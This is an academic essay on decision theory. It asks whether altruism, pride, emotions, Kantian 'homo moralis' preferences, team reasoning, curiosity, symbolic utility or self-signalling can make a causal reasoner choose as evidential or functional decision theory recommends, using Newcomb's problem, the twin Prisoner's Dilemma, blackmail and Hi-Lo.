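Schwarz accepts that agents often do better by staying silent in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma and by defying blackmailers, and that one might expect evolution to have favoured agents who do so. But he denies that such agents need FDT, because a designer could keep CDT and change the utility function instead. If each twin cares about the other's sentence as much as her own, he argues, silence becomes the dominant option. A blackmail victim with a strong sense of pride would rather ruin both himself and the blackmailer than pay her.

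The claim about the twins is nearly right. Let *w* be the weight a prisoner puts on her twin's sentence, so her utility is minus her own years in prison, minus *w* times her twin's. She is selfish if *w* is 0 and cares equally about both sentences if *w* is 1.

If the twin stays silent, silence is worth −1 − *w* and confessing is worth −10*w*.

If the twin confesses, silence is worth −10 and confessing is worth −5 − 5*w*.

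If her twin stays silent, a prisoner does better to stay silent too when *w* is above 1/9, so a little affection is enough. If her twin confesses, silence is better only when *w* is above 1. A prisoner who cares equally about both of them (*w* = 1) is indifferent in that case, because they will serve ten years in total whatever she does. Silence is therefore only weakly dominant for her, meaning that it is never worse than confessing and is better if the twin stays silent.

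If *w* is between 1/9 and 1, her best choice depends on what she expects her twin to do. At *w* = 1/2, she should stay silent if she thinks there is more than a 5/12 chance that her twin will. Two such prisoners serve one year each if they trust each other to stay silent and five years each if they don't, although both would prefer one year each. CDT doesn't specify which choice they should expect from each other. An EDT agent who is sure that her twin will match her doesn't need this trust, because she is comparing one year with five.

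In the blackmail problem, publication costs the victim $1,000,000 and payment costs him $1,000, so pride would make a causal reasoner refuse only if refusing were worth more than $999,000 to him. Publication also costs the blackmailer $1,000,000, so spite could have the same effect. If he would give up 99.8 cents to take a dollar from her, he would be just about willing to refuse.

The altruism that helps in one problem does harm in the blackmail problem. Suppose the victim cares about the blackmailer as much as he cares about himself. Paying her then loses nothing overall, since it only moves $1,000 between them, while refusing destroys $2,000,000, so he pays even more readily than a selfish man would. Schwarz's agent therefore has to care about some people and resent others, depending on how they treat it. Human beings do this, but they need several desires to do what FDT is meant to do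 with one rule.

A man too proud to pay blackmail also ignores how accurately the blackmailer predicts who will refuse, which an FDT agent takes into account. If the blackmailer mistakes one refuser in a hundred for someone who would pay, an FDT agent pays, while the proud man refuses and loses more money on average.

### Emotions as commitments

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argues that some emotions exist because they solve problems of this kind. In one of his examples, Jones owns a $200 briefcase that Smith would like to steal. Jones could get it back by going to court, but he would lose $300 in earnings. If Jones cares only about money, he won't go to court, and if Smith knows this, he can steal the briefcase safely. But if Smith knows that Jones would be angry enough to go to court at a loss, he will leave the briefcase alone. Similarly, someone who would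 feel very guilty about cheating a business partner can be trusted even when cheating would go undetected, so other people want to do business with him.

Frank's Jones can be a causal reasoner throughout. Going to court costs him $100 more than the briefcase is worth, and he goes because satisfying his anger is worth more than $100 to him. The benefit comes earlier, when Smith recognises what sort of person Jones is. Frank therefore emphasises signs of emotion that are hard to fake, such as blushing or a change in the voice. Economists who study how preferences evolve also assume that others can recognise a person's preferences when they explain altruism or spite as a form of commitment. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, trace the idea to Thomas Schelling's 1960 work and note that such preferences can benefit those who have them if other people know or believe that they do.

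This is close to Newcomb's problem. Smith predicts what Jones would do and acts on the prediction, and by the time Jones decides whether to go to court, he can't change it. Unlike most people facing Newcomb's problem, Jones has an emotion that favours the profitable disposition.

### The problem that ordinary emotions leave out

Altruism doesn't change a causal reasoner's choice in Newcomb's problem, because usually nobody else gains or loses by it. Anger doesn't either, because the predictor has done nothing wrong. If the predictor pays out her own money, and a causal reasoner values her dollars more than his own, he will leave the thousand behind. But he will also hope that box B is empty, whereas an EDT agent leaves the thousand because she hopes to find the million there.

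Schwarz says his redesigned agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, whether they are opaque or transparent. He doesn't think this matters much, because situations like this practically never arise in a world like ours.

A defender of FDT could reply that Frank's examples are such situations. People constantly judge one another's characters and decide on that basis whom to hire, trust or rob. Their judgments don't have to be very accurate, since with the sums of money in Newcomb's problem, EDT and FDT recommend one-boxing even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. Emotions handle the kinds of prediction that were common in our ancestors' lives, but an agent that relies on them needs a new emotion for each new kind.

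The defender could also object that Schwarz has changed the question. A prisoner who cares equally about herself and her twin would serve nine years to spare her twin ten. A selfish prisoner who follows FDT would not serve a day for her twin's sake, and stays silent only because she expects a shorter sentence herself. FDT is a theory of how to pursue whatever goals an agent has, and changing those goals doesn't show how to pursue the original ones. Schwarz concedes part of this when he says that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes, in a world like ours, if they followed FDT.

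Schwarz does not accept that this makes FDT right. A commenter on his post, artifax, argued that when predictors are reliable but fallible, agents meet situations that favour CDT less often than those that favour FDT. Schwarz replied that a better test is how well an agent does across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how it came to face them. He thinks selfish causal reasoners generally do better on that test than selfish FDT agents, because they pay the blackmailer and take the visible thousand. He admits he can't prove that his test is better.

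Changing the agent's desires also avoids some of FDT's stranger advice. In one of Schwarz's examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather exist and be miserable, so FDT tells him to have children. A causal reasoner considers only the effects of having children, so it would not have them to secure its own birth, however much affection or pride it felt.

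### *Homo moralis* and its match with EDT

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull have a model of moral motivation that looks much more like a non-causal theory than altruism does. They arrived at it by asking which preferences natural selection would favour, but it can be considered separately from that question. Two people play a game in which they have the same options and the same payoffs. Write π(x, y) for the material payoff to someone who does x when the other does y. Alger and Weibull give *homo moralis* the utility function

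u(x, y) = (1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x).

The first term is what the agent actually gets, and the second is what it would get if the other player also did x. The number κ (kappa), between 0 and 1, is the agent's degree of morality. An agent with κ = 0 is selfish, while one with κ = 1 does whatever would be best for it if everyone did the same. Alger and Weibull compare this to Immanuel Kant's rule that one should act only on principles one could will to be universal laws.

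Now consider a selfish agent who follows EDT. She believes that with probability κ the other player will copy her choice, whatever it is, and that otherwise he will do y regardless. Conditional on her doing x, there is a probability of κ that she gets π(x, x) and a probability of 1 − κ that she gets π(x, y). The value that EDT gives to x is therefore

V(x) = κ × π(x, x) + (1 − κ) × π(x, y).

This is the utility function of *homo moralis*. If the two agents have the same κ, they evaluate every option identically in every game of this kind.

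In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, if the other prisoner stays silent, silence is worth −1 and confessing is worth −5κ, because the agent would go free but gives weight κ to the other prisoner's five years. Silence is then better when κ is above 1/5. If the other prisoner confesses, silence is worth −10(1 − κ) − κ, or −10 + 9κ, and confessing is worth −5, so silence is better when κ is above 5/9.

| What the prisoner expects | Altruism: stays silent if *w* is above | *Homo moralis* or EDT: stays silent if κ is above |
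|---|---|---|
| The other stays silent | 1/9 | 1/5 |
| Either choice is equally likely | 3/7 | 3/7 |
| The other confesses | 1 | 5/9 |

In the right-hand column, the EDT agent's expectation is about what the other prisoner will do if he doesn't copy her. The middle row gives the first section's EDT threshold in another form. If there is a 3/7 chance that the other prisoner copies her, and he otherwise matches her half the time, the total probability of a match is 5/7.

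The formula can be extended to Newcomb's problem by treating the prediction as the other player's choice. *Homo moralis* then takes one box if κ is above 1/1000. It values leaving the thousand at κ × $1,000,000, which is the same value a causal reasoner would have to place on leaving it to copy EDT, with κ equal to 2*p* − 1. But it is hard to see this as morality. Kant's rule is about what would happen if other people acted as I do, and the predictor isn't choosing between boxes. Alger and Weibull point out that when a person's payoff doesn't depend on what others do, the right thing for *homo moralis* to do is maximise that payoff. If the rule applies only to other people facing boxes of their own, *homo moralis* takes both boxes. EDT needs no such extension, since a prediction can be evidence whether or not the predictor is in the agent's position.

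### A taste or a belief?

For *homo moralis*, κ measures how much the agent cares about doing what would be best if others did it too, whereas for the EDT agent it measures how strongly correlated she thinks the other player's choice is with hers. Fosgerau and Weibull (2026), in *Moral Consumers and the Environment*, call κ "a preference parameter, not a belief". Alger and Weibull (2016), in *Evolution and Kantian morality*, say that *homo moralis* has correct expectations about what others will do but still evaluates its own actions partly by what would happen if others did the same.

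The difference matters when the agent learns something about the other player. Suppose a prisoner hears that the person in the other cell is a stranger who will decide by tossing a coin. If her κ was a belief, it drops to zero and she confesses, but if it was a taste, it doesn't change, and she stays silent if it is above 3/7. The two kinds of agent also choose differently if she hears instead that her twin has already chosen silence. An EDT agent can then learn nothing more about her twin from her own choice, so she confesses to save herself a year, while *homo moralis* stays silent if κ is above 1/5.

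An example that Ariel Rubinstein suggested to Alger and Weibull makes the point in another way. Two people each choose between two actions. If they choose the same action, both get nothing. If they choose differently, the one who took the first action gets 2 and the other gets 1. A visitor arrives in a country where everyone always takes the first action. A selfish visitor takes the second and gets 1, and so does an altruist. A visitor with κ = 1 chooses at random, because if everyone did that, the average payoff would be 3/4, and no other rule that everyone followed would do better. He knows perfectly well that the natives will not choose at random. An EDT agent would do the same only if she wrongly believed that they would follow her rule. (The natives would rather meet the selfish visitor, who always gives them their best result.)

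Two papers each supply half of the match between *homo moralis* and EDT. Daley and Sadowski (2017), in *Magical thinking*, describe players who act as if choosing an action made their opponents more likely to choose it too. Their formula is the one above, with κ as the probability that the opponent will match the player's choice. In the games they study, they say, evidential reasoning is "observationally equivalent" to magical thinking, although they regard magical thinking as a mistake. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2024) say in a footnote to *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* that the moral concern of *homo moralis* has a similar mathematical effect to this false belief.

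The formula therefore has a third reading, magical thinking, in which a selfish causal reasoner wrongly believes that her choice influences the other player's. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe favor the reading in terms of preferences, partly because it doesn't require false beliefs. That is an advantage over magical thinking but not over EDT, since an EDT agent can correctly expect her twin to probably choose as she does without believing that she influences him.

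### How morality differs from altruism and pride

Altruism and pride can't match EDT as closely as morality does, whatever numbers we choose, because they respond differently when the payoffs change. Suppose the authorities offer a prisoner who confesses alone a reward worth a year of freedom. This makes confessing more tempting. But an altruist who expects her twin to confess becomes more willing to stay silent, because her silence would now earn the twin a reward. The weight at which she prefers silence falls from 1 to 5/6. For *homo moralis* and the EDT agent, the threshold stays at 5/9, since neither cares what the twin gets. Daley and Sadowski's *Supplement to "Magical Thinking"* (2016) proves more generally that magical thinking is distinct from altruism in Prisoner's Dilemmas, and also from a dislike of inequality and a wish to repay kindness.

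Pride in staying silent would have to change with the stakes. To choose as *homo moralis* does in the twin problem, a causal reasoner would need to value silence for its own sake at 4κ/(1 − κ) years, where 4 is the number of years each twin saves if both stay silent rather than both confessing. If the sentence for joint confession rose from five years to nine, the value of silence would have to double, but that value would not depend on how tempting it was to confess. Daley and Sadowski consider such a "warm glow", a good feeling from the act of cooperating, and find this pattern hard to explain. The pattern makes more sense for *homo moralis*, which cares about how much everyone would gain by acting as it does.

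In Fosgerau and Weibull's model of shoppers, suppose a flight does $100 of environmental damage, spread over a large population. A shopper with κ = 0.3 buys a ticket only if it is worth at least $30 more to her than its price. If the government adds a $100 tax and she knows that the revenue is returned to the population, she buys whenever the ticket is worth more to her than its new price, because the damage and the refund would cancel out if everyone flew. A shopper with a fixed warm glow from staying at home would still demand the extra $30. A selfish EDT agent who thought that each of the others would copy her with probability 0.3 would again choose exactly as *homo moralis* does.

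*From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) classifies the preferences of *homo moralis* as outcome-based when the payoffs are money, while Alger and Weibull say that these preferences differ sharply from any preferences over how payoffs are distributed. The disagreement is mostly about words. *Homo moralis* may care only about money or years in prison, but that includes amounts that nobody will receive. If a prisoner stays silent and her twin confesses, she serves ten years and he serves none, which gives her a utility of −10 + 9κ. If the sentence for joint silence had been three years instead of one, her utility would have been −10 + 7κ, although each twin would have served the same time as before. Her utility is therefore a function over outcomes only if outcomes are fine-grained enough to include the sentences the twins would have received if they had both stayed silent.

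This is a kind of redescription, but a much more modest one than the table of values needed to copy EDT in every problem. *Homo moralis* has a single number that stays the same when the payoffs or the evidence change, so describing someone this way is a substantive claim about what they want.

### Reasoning as if everyone will do the same

Other theorists keep the payoffs the same and change how players reason. The economist John Roemer proposed what he calls Kantian optimisation. As *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) explains it, a player considering a change to her action assumes that everyone else will change theirs in the same proportion, and maximises her own payoff on that assumption. The players are in a Kantian equilibrium if none of them would prefer everyone to raise or lower their contributions by the same factor.

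Two neighbours, Mara and Tom, look after a shared garden. Each hour that either of them works is worth $4 to each of them. Working x hours is as bad for Mara as losing x² dollars. Tom has a bad back, so for him it is as bad as losing 4x² dollars.

| | Mara's hours | Tom's hours |
|---|---|---|
| Each maximises own payoff, taking the other's work as given | 2 | 0.5 |
| Each cares equally about both payoffs | 4 | 1 |
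| Kantian optimisation | 3 | 1.5 |

In the last row, each neighbour gets $18 of benefit from 4.5 hours of work and bears $9 of effort. If both multiplied their hours by a factor r, each would get a net benefit of 18r − 9r² dollars, which is highest when r is 1, so neither wants a proportional change.

Two causal reasoners could also produce the last row if Mara gave Tom's payoff half the weight of her own and Tom gave Mara's twice the weight of his own. But these weights depend on how hard gardening is for each of them. If Tom's back recovered and gardening was no harder for him than for Mara, under Kantian optimisation they would each work four hours, and both weights would have to be 1. Mara's concern for Tom would have to double because his back was better. A simpler explanation is that she cares only about herself throughout and reasons in Roemer's way.

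*Homo moralis* doesn't reproduce the last row either. Alger and Weibull handle unequal positions by supposing that each person was equally likely to be in either. With κ = 1, Mara would then work four hours and Tom one, as they would if they cared equally about each other. The two theories agree in this example only if the costs are equal, so they are different theories even though both draw on Kant.

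*Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) quotes the philosopher Jon Elster's objection that Kantian optimisation seems to rest on magical thinking, because players act as if they could influence things outside their control. Causal decision theorists say much the same about one-boxing, and one can give the same reply to both objections. Mara may think that the right way to evaluate a change is to suppose that she and Tom both make it, without believing that Tom will work longer because she does. Whether this is a good way to reason is disputed, but if she does reason this way, a list of her wants and beliefs doesn't include that fact.

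### Team reasoning and the Hi-Lo game

Michael Bacharach, Robert Sugden and Natalie Gold developed a theory in which a group can be the decision-maker. A person who reasons as a member of a team asks what *we* should do, rather than asking, as an individual would, what she should do given what others will probably do. She finds the combination of actions that is best for the group and does her part in it. Bacharach thought that people slip into this way of thinking when they see themselves as members of a group, and he allowed for some chance that the others don't. Sugden put more emphasis on whether each person has reason to believe that the others will do their part.

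Their favourite example is a game called Hi-Lo. Two people who can't communicate each pick High or Low, and both always receive the same amount:

| | Other picks High | Other picks Low |
|---|---|---|
| Pick High | $2 | $0 |
| Pick Low | $0 | $1 |

High is obviously the right choice, but explaining why is surprisingly hard. A causal reasoner who wants money should pick High if she thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the other player will, and Low if she thinks the chance is smaller. But what the other player will do depends on what he expects her to do, and so on without end. If each expects the other to pick Low, each does best by picking Low. Team reasoners avoid this regress because each picks High on the grounds that both picking High is best for the pair.

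Advocates of team reasoning say that changing the payoffs can't explain why players choose High in the Hi-Lo game. They are right about altruism. Both players already get the same amount, so caring about the other at weight *w* just multiplies every payoff by 1 + *w*, and Low remains the best reply to Low. A dislike of inequality doesn't help for the same reason. Altruism has a similar limitation in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. With a weight between 1/9 and 1, staying silent together becomes stable, but confessing together remains stable too, and altruism gives the twins no way to choose the better outcome.

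For *homo moralis*, if the other player picks Low, picking High is worth 2κ and picking Low is worth 1. When κ is above 1/2, High is better whatever the other player does, so the regress never starts. A selfish causal reasoner should also pick High if she thinks that more than a third of the people she might be playing with have a κ above 1/2. Daley and Sadowski get a similar result from magical thinking. In games where one way of coordinating is better for everyone, their model predicts that people will settle on it unless it is too risky, and the risk they will accept depends on how common magical thinkers are.

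A defender of team reasoning can reasonably object that the term π(x, x) builds team reasoning into the utility function, because it measures what the agent would get if both players did the same thing. But the two accounts still make different predictions. If the prizes are $10 and $9, *homo moralis* needs a κ above 9/10 to pick High when it expects the other player to pick Low, while a team reasoner picks High however close the prizes are.

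EDT can do the same without any idea of a team. If a selfish EDT agent thinks the other player is equally likely to match her whichever option she picks, she will pick High because its prize is larger. Hi-Lo is therefore good evidence that altruism isn't enough, but people who pick High may be reasoning as a team, treating their own choice as evidence, or acting on a strong enough taste for doing what would be best if everyone did it.

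## Can curiosity or another drive lead an agent to a non-causal theory?

Curiosity can lead a causal reasoner to take only one box, but usually just once or occasionally, and it doesn't change the agent's decision rule. The pleasure of expecting good news and the desire to follow EDT for its own sake both come closer to copying EDT. Hardly anyone has written about curiosity as a route to a non-causal theory, so the answer has to rely on research into curiosity itself and on philosophers' and economists' work on related motives.

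### What a curious agent wants to see

Nadia is a very curious causal reasoner who faces Newcomb's problem. If she is curious only about whether box B is full, she still takes both boxes, because she will open box B either way.

She might want to see what happens if she leaves the thousand behind, but this would teach her only two things that taking both boxes wouldn't. One is what it feels like to walk away from $1,000. The other is whether the predictor can foresee that she will, since someone who always takes both boxes tests the predictor only on two-boxing. She doesn't need to leave the money to learn what she would find in box B if she did. She believes that her choice can't change the contents, so if she takes both boxes and finds box B empty, she concludes that it would have been empty anyway.

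Suppose these discoveries are worth $1,500 to Nadia. She then takes one box, as Daniel does to avoid shame. But Daniel would be ashamed every time he took both boxes, whereas Nadia's curiosity fades. If a second trial is worth only $750 to her, she goes back to taking both. Over ten rounds, each with a new prediction of reliability 0.99, she can expect $990,000 from the first round and $11,000 from each of the others, or $1,089,000 in all. Ruth, who follows EDT, can expect $9,900,000.

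Animals also delay or give up rewards to satisfy their curiosity. In *Natural curiosity*, Nagel (2023) argues that curiosity is a desire for knowledge for its own sake, and collects evidence that it can compete with hunger. Rats that have gone without food for a day will explore fresh bedding before they eat, and rhesus monkeys give up some juice to learn the results of gambles even though they can't use the information.

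Rats also get bored. A rat that has just explored the left branch of a maze tends to choose the right branch next. Nagel points out that this suits a forager, because the longer it has been away from a place, the more likely food is to have appeared there. Nadia might similarly leave the thousand again after a few years, in case the predictor has changed, but that would be an occasional habit rather than a standing disposition to one-box.

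Curiosity varies with how good the predictor is, but not in the way that EDT's advice does. Nagel borrows an example from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a curious agent soon loses interest both in a television showing static and in a dark room. The static has no pattern to learn, and the agent learns everything about the room at once. A predictor who tosses a coin is like the static, and one whom Nadia already knows to be infallible is like the dark room. Nadia should be most curious when she doesn't know how good the predictor is, whereas an EDT agent has the strongest reason to one-box when certain that the predictor is never wrong.

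Curiosity helps even less in the other problems. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, Nadia learns her twin's choice whether or not she confesses. In the blackmail problem, she could learn whether the threat was real only by refusing to pay, and if it was real, refusing would cost her $999,000 more than paying.

### Curiosity without the drive

An agent can also explore without being curious. Nate Soares, who wrote the FDT paper with Yudkowsky, argues in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that a capable AI system would have to do many of the things curiosity makes people do. For example, it would have to notice surprises and keep attending to them until it had an explanation. But it could do this because it had worked out that knowledge would help with its other goals. Soares thinks people often confuse this useful behaviour with the drive that evolved to produce it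 in humans, and with the value humans place on discovery for its own sake.

An agent that explores only when it calculates that the information might improve a later choice would behave differently from Nadia in Newcomb's problem. If such an agent reasons causally and wants only money, it takes both boxes however reliable the predictor is. It therefore has no reason to leave the thousand as an experiment, unless it can use the result in some other way, such as by betting on the predictor's next success.

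An EDT agent might have such a reason, because she takes one box only if she thinks the predictor's reliability is above 0.5005. If she expects to face the problem many times, it could be worth giving up some money early on to find out how reliable the predictor is. Whether it makes sense to explore therefore depends on the decision theory the agent already has, so this kind of exploration can't explain why she has that theory.

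One commenter on Soares's post adds that an agent which explores in the best possible way might look curious to an observer while placing no value on information for its own sake. Another commenter expects powerful AI systems to have a real drive by default, because an agent has to become very capable before it can plan its way to the benefits of curiosity, and a drive helps it get there. (Whether exploring could teach an agent a lasting habit of one-boxing is a question about training.)

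### Acts that stand for something

Someone might also leave the thousand because of what doing so stands for. Nozick calls this value symbolic utility in his 1991 lectures, *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*. He proposes that an act can get utility from a situation it symbolises as well as from those it is likely to produce. For instance, a compulsive hand-washer may wash because clean hands stand for freedom from guilt.

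Nozick's more everyday example is a person who adopts the principle of never eating between meals. Each snack stands for all the snacks she might ever eat, so a single biscuit seems as bad as a lifetime of overeating. Breaking the rule once is also evidence that she will break it again, and her discouragement may make another lapse more likely. A causal reasoner would take the discouragement into account, but Nozick thinks that what an act symbolises also matters in its own right. He suggests that we can recognise symbolic utility when people persist with an act despite strong evidence that it doesn't have the effect they supposedly want. He thinks some anti-drug measures may be like this.

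In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Nozick combined symbolic utility with the two older theories. *Nozick's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes his proposal as a weighted sum of causal, evidential and symbolic utility:

Value(A) = Wc × Causal(A) + We × Evidential(A) + Ws × Symbolic(A)

Here Causal(A) and Evidential(A) are the expected utilities that CDT and EDT assign to act A, and the three W's are the weights the agent gives to each kind of value.

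The first two terms change the decision rule but not what the agent wants. Suppose an agent wants only money, gives causal and evidential utility equal weight, and gives no weight to symbols. At a reliability of 0.99, it would leave behind a visible sum of up to $490,000, half of what Ruth would leave. With the usual $1,000 in box A, it would take one box even if it gave evidential utility only about a thousandth of the weight it gave causal utility. A rule of this kind is a non-causal theory, even though one of its terms comes from CDT.

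The symbolic term is harder to classify. If leaving the thousand always has a symbolic value of $1,500 to someone, a causal reasoner can treat that value exactly as Daniel treats his shame. But Nozick denies that symbolic utility follows an expected-value formula. A half chance of achieving a goal needn't have half the symbolic value of achieving it, and may have none.

Suppose the agent can also hand the decision to a machine that tosses a fair coin and takes one box on heads and both on tails. Apart from whatever is in box B, the agent values taking one box at $1,500 and taking both at $1,000. By the usual expected utility formula, the machine is worth $1,250. But if letting a machine decide symbolises nothing, it is worth only $500, from the half chance of getting the thousand. The agent then ranks a coin toss between two options below both of them, which an expected utility maximiser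 never does.

We could restore the usual formula by treating leaving the thousand behind by choice and leaving it behind by luck as different outcomes. The symbolic term then belongs in the utility function. If we don't distinguish outcomes this finely, the term belongs in the decision rule, where Nozick puts it. In this case, at least, whether the term counts as a want or as part of the rule depends partly on how we choose to describe outcomes.

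### Good news about oneself

Other acts matter to people because of what they reveal. *Self-signaling and self-control* (Prelec and Bodner, 2003) models people as unsure of their own characters and learning about them from their choices. Someone who takes a dollar from the collection plate when nobody is looking learns that she is a thief, just as she would if she took everything on it.

Let θ (theta) be some trait of hers, such as generosity. It influences what she chooses, but she can't observe it directly. The total utility of choosing *x* is

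u(x, θ) + λ × Σ V(θ) × [f(θ | x) − f(θ)].

The first term is the ordinary utility of the outcome. V(θ) is how pleased she would be to learn for certain that she had trait θ. Her credences about the trait are f(θ) before she chooses and f(θ | x) afterwards, so the sum measures how much better or worse she thinks of herself after choosing. The number λ (lambda) is how much this change in her opinion of herself matters to her.

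*A Response to Prelec* discusses an ex-smoker who is tempted to have one cigarette. In itself, the cigarette would do her more good than harm, but smoking it would be bad news about her. We can apply Prelec and Bodner's numerical example here, in which the strength of a temptation is the sum of a lasting inclination and the pull of the moment, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Suppose the downsides of smoking the cigarette, apart from what it would reveal about her, come to 2/3. If she didn't care what it revealed, she would smoke whenever the temptation was above 2/3, which is seven times out of nine.

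Now suppose she wants her lasting inclination to be weak, with V equal to 1 minus its strength and λ equal to 1. She then smokes only when the temptation is above 1, which is half the time. At that threshold, she would estimate her inclination at 2/3 on average if she smoked and 1/3 if she abstained. The difference of 1/3 exactly cancels what she would gain by smoking when the temptation is 1.

This calculation assumes that she accounts for her own wish for good news. Prelec and Bodner point out that giving 25 cents to charity shows little generosity if the donor gave it to feel generous. Someone who reasons this carefully doesn't come to think better of herself on average. She keeps abstaining because a single lapse would make her think worse of herself.

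On Prelec and Bodner's account, self-signalling is an addition to the utility function, and the decision rule can stay the same. Their model looks a lot like EDT because the ex-smoker acts on the conditional credence f(θ | x), although smoking doesn't change her lasting inclination. But they treat diagnostic utility as one more pleasure to weigh against the others, and her choice causes that pleasure, so a causal reasoner who wants to think well of herself will abstain too. An EDT agent who cares about her inclination itself, rather than her beliefs about it, would get the same formula. We could distinguish the two agents by offering each a pill that erased all memory of the choice a moment later. The causal reasoner would then have little reason to abstain, but the EDT agent would have as much reason as before.

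This kind of motive can copy EDT remarkably well in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the boxes stay shut for an hour after the agent chooses, and a causal reasoner enjoys expecting to be rich. Let *h* be the value to him, in dollars, of an hour spent certain that box B is full, and suppose that being half sure is worth half as much. After taking one box, he is confident to degree *p* that it is full, and after taking both he is confident to degree 1 − *p*. Taking one box therefore gives him extra hope worth

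*h* × (2*p* − 1).

At a reliability of 0.99, he takes one box if *h* is more than about $1,020. The bonus that a causal reasoner needs to copy EDT has the same formula, with 1,000,000 in place of *h*. So if he values the hour of hope as much as the million, he matches Ruth's choice at every reliability, including when the predictor only tosses a coin. Daniel's shame can't do this because it is fixed, whereas hope varies with the conditional credences that EDT uses.

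Few people would pay a million dollars for an hour of hope. He also differs from Ruth in other situations. If the boxes opened immediately, he would take both, because he would have no time to enjoy his hope. He would also pay for a drug that made him certain he was rich, whereas Ruth would rather have the money.

### Wanting to follow a theory

Some people value being rational, and someone who thought EDT was the correct account of rationality might want to follow it for its own sake. Suppose Owen is a causal reasoner who would pay $1,500 to do whatever EDT recommends for a person who wants only money. In Newcomb's problem, he takes one box if the predictor is 99% reliable and both if the predictor tosses a coin, because that is what EDT recommends in each case.

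Unlike the utility function that copies EDT's values act by act, this is a single desire that stays the same when the evidence changes, and a person could easily have it. But like Daniel, Owen would take both boxes if the visible one held $2,000. To match Ruth in every version of the problem with a million dollars at stake, he would have to value following EDT at about a million dollars.

Owen has to use both rules. He works out what EDT recommends, then uses CDT to decide whether doing it is worth the cost. He sees the $1,000 he leaves behind as the price of being rational, whereas Ruth thinks leaving it is the way to get rich. If his desire were strong enough, it would be hard to tell them apart by their choices.

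Desires about decision theories can also be impossible to satisfy. In a 2019 blog post, *A desire that thwarts decision theory*, Schwarz considers someone who wants *not* to maximise expected utility. If this is her only basic desire and she is certain of it, he argues, all her options have the same expected utility. Any option she chooses therefore maximises expected utility, so she can never get what she wants.

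The problem is worse if she wants something else as well. Suppose she can have an apple or a banana. She likes apples, and having one is worth 1 to her. Choosing an option that does not maximise expected utility is worth 3. We can then try each possible answer to the question of which option is best:

| Suppose the best option is | Value of the apple | Value of the banana | Then the best option is |
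|---|---|---|---|
| The apple alone | 1 | 3 | The banana |
| The banana alone | 4 | 0 | The apple |
| Both equally | 1 | 0 | The apple |

Each supposition contradicts itself, so Schwarz concludes that at least one of the options has no well-defined expected utility. This is awkward for anyone who, like Schwarz, wants decision theory to place few limits on what people may ultimately desire. It also means that adding a desire to an agent's utility function doesn't always produce another utility function.

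Owen's desire doesn't have this problem, because it refers to what EDT recommends for someone who wants only money, and that doesn't depend on what Owen wants. But he might instead want to do what EDT recommends given *all* his desires, including this one. Suppose satisfying this desire is worth $2,000,000 to him. If EDT recommends taking one box, then by EDT's standard taking one is worth $2,990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. If it recommends taking both, taking one is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $2,011,000. Either recommendation is consistent, and his desires don't determine which one EDT makes.

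If an agent wants to follow EDT, there is always at least one act that EDT can consistently recommend. An act that is best by EDT's standard without this desire only becomes better when the desire adds a bonus to it. A strong desire to *avoid* following EDT, again taking all desires into account, leads to a contradiction, as in Schwarz's example. If this desire is also worth $2,000,000, then whichever act EDT recommends, the other becomes better by EDT's standard. The contradiction therefore comes from wanting to avoid the theory's recommendation.

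### The tickle defence

In the cases so far, drives have helped causal reasoners choose as EDT recommends. For an EDT agent, knowing about a drive can have the opposite effect and lead her to two-box. This is the idea behind the tickle defence of EDT, named after an imaginary agent who feels a tickle in one finger whenever the million is in the box. Once she has noticed whether she feels the tickle, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box.

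In Eells's argument, the agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires takes the place of the tickle. He assumed that the common cause of her choice and the prediction affects her choice only through those beliefs and desires. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument formally. Let T be a complete description of the agent's beliefs and desires. Once she knows T, learning whether the common cause is present tells her nothing more about how she will choose, and so her choice tells her nothing more about the common cause or about the state S of the box:

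P(S | A and T) = P(S | T).

EDT and CDT then use the same probabilities, so both recommend taking both boxes.

Suppose the predictor measures how curious people are and fills box B for those who are curious enough to leave the thousand. Suppose also that an EDT agent has Nadia's original curiosity and knows it, and that 99% of people like her have a full box whatever they choose. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about box B, so the million is no longer a reason to leave the thousand. For her, taking one box is worth $990,000 plus $1,500 for her curiosity, and taking both is worth $990,000 plus $1,000. She takes one box only because she is curious, and a causal reasoner with the same curiosity would do the same.

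Eells's argument assumes that the agent already knows her beliefs and desires when she chooses, but she may still be working them out. Brian Skyrms modelled this process as a series of small steps. At each step, the agent becomes more confident that she will choose whichever act currently looks better according to EDT. As she becomes more certain of her choice, it gives her less evidence about whether the box is full. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing looks better as long as the probability of a full box is higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing by more than 0.001, the ratio of $1,000 to $1,000,000. An agent who starts out undecided leans increasingly towards one-boxing until this difference falls to 0.001. The two acts then look equally good, so she stops, still slightly unsure what she will do.

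Huttegger (2023) thinks the agent has stopped deliberating too soon. If her choice is still evidence about the box, she has more to learn about herself, even if the two acts look equally good. In the model in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, the difference between the two conditional probabilities keeps shrinking as she deliberates. She may lean towards one box at first, but once the difference drops below 0.001, taking both looks better, and she ends up certain that she will take both.

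Huttegger's model requires the agent to assign probabilities to her own acts while she is still deciding between them. Some philosophers, including Wolfgang Spohn, have questioned whether that makes sense, but Huttegger simply assumes that it does. He also assumes that deliberating will keep giving her information about herself, though he admits that it sometimes won't.

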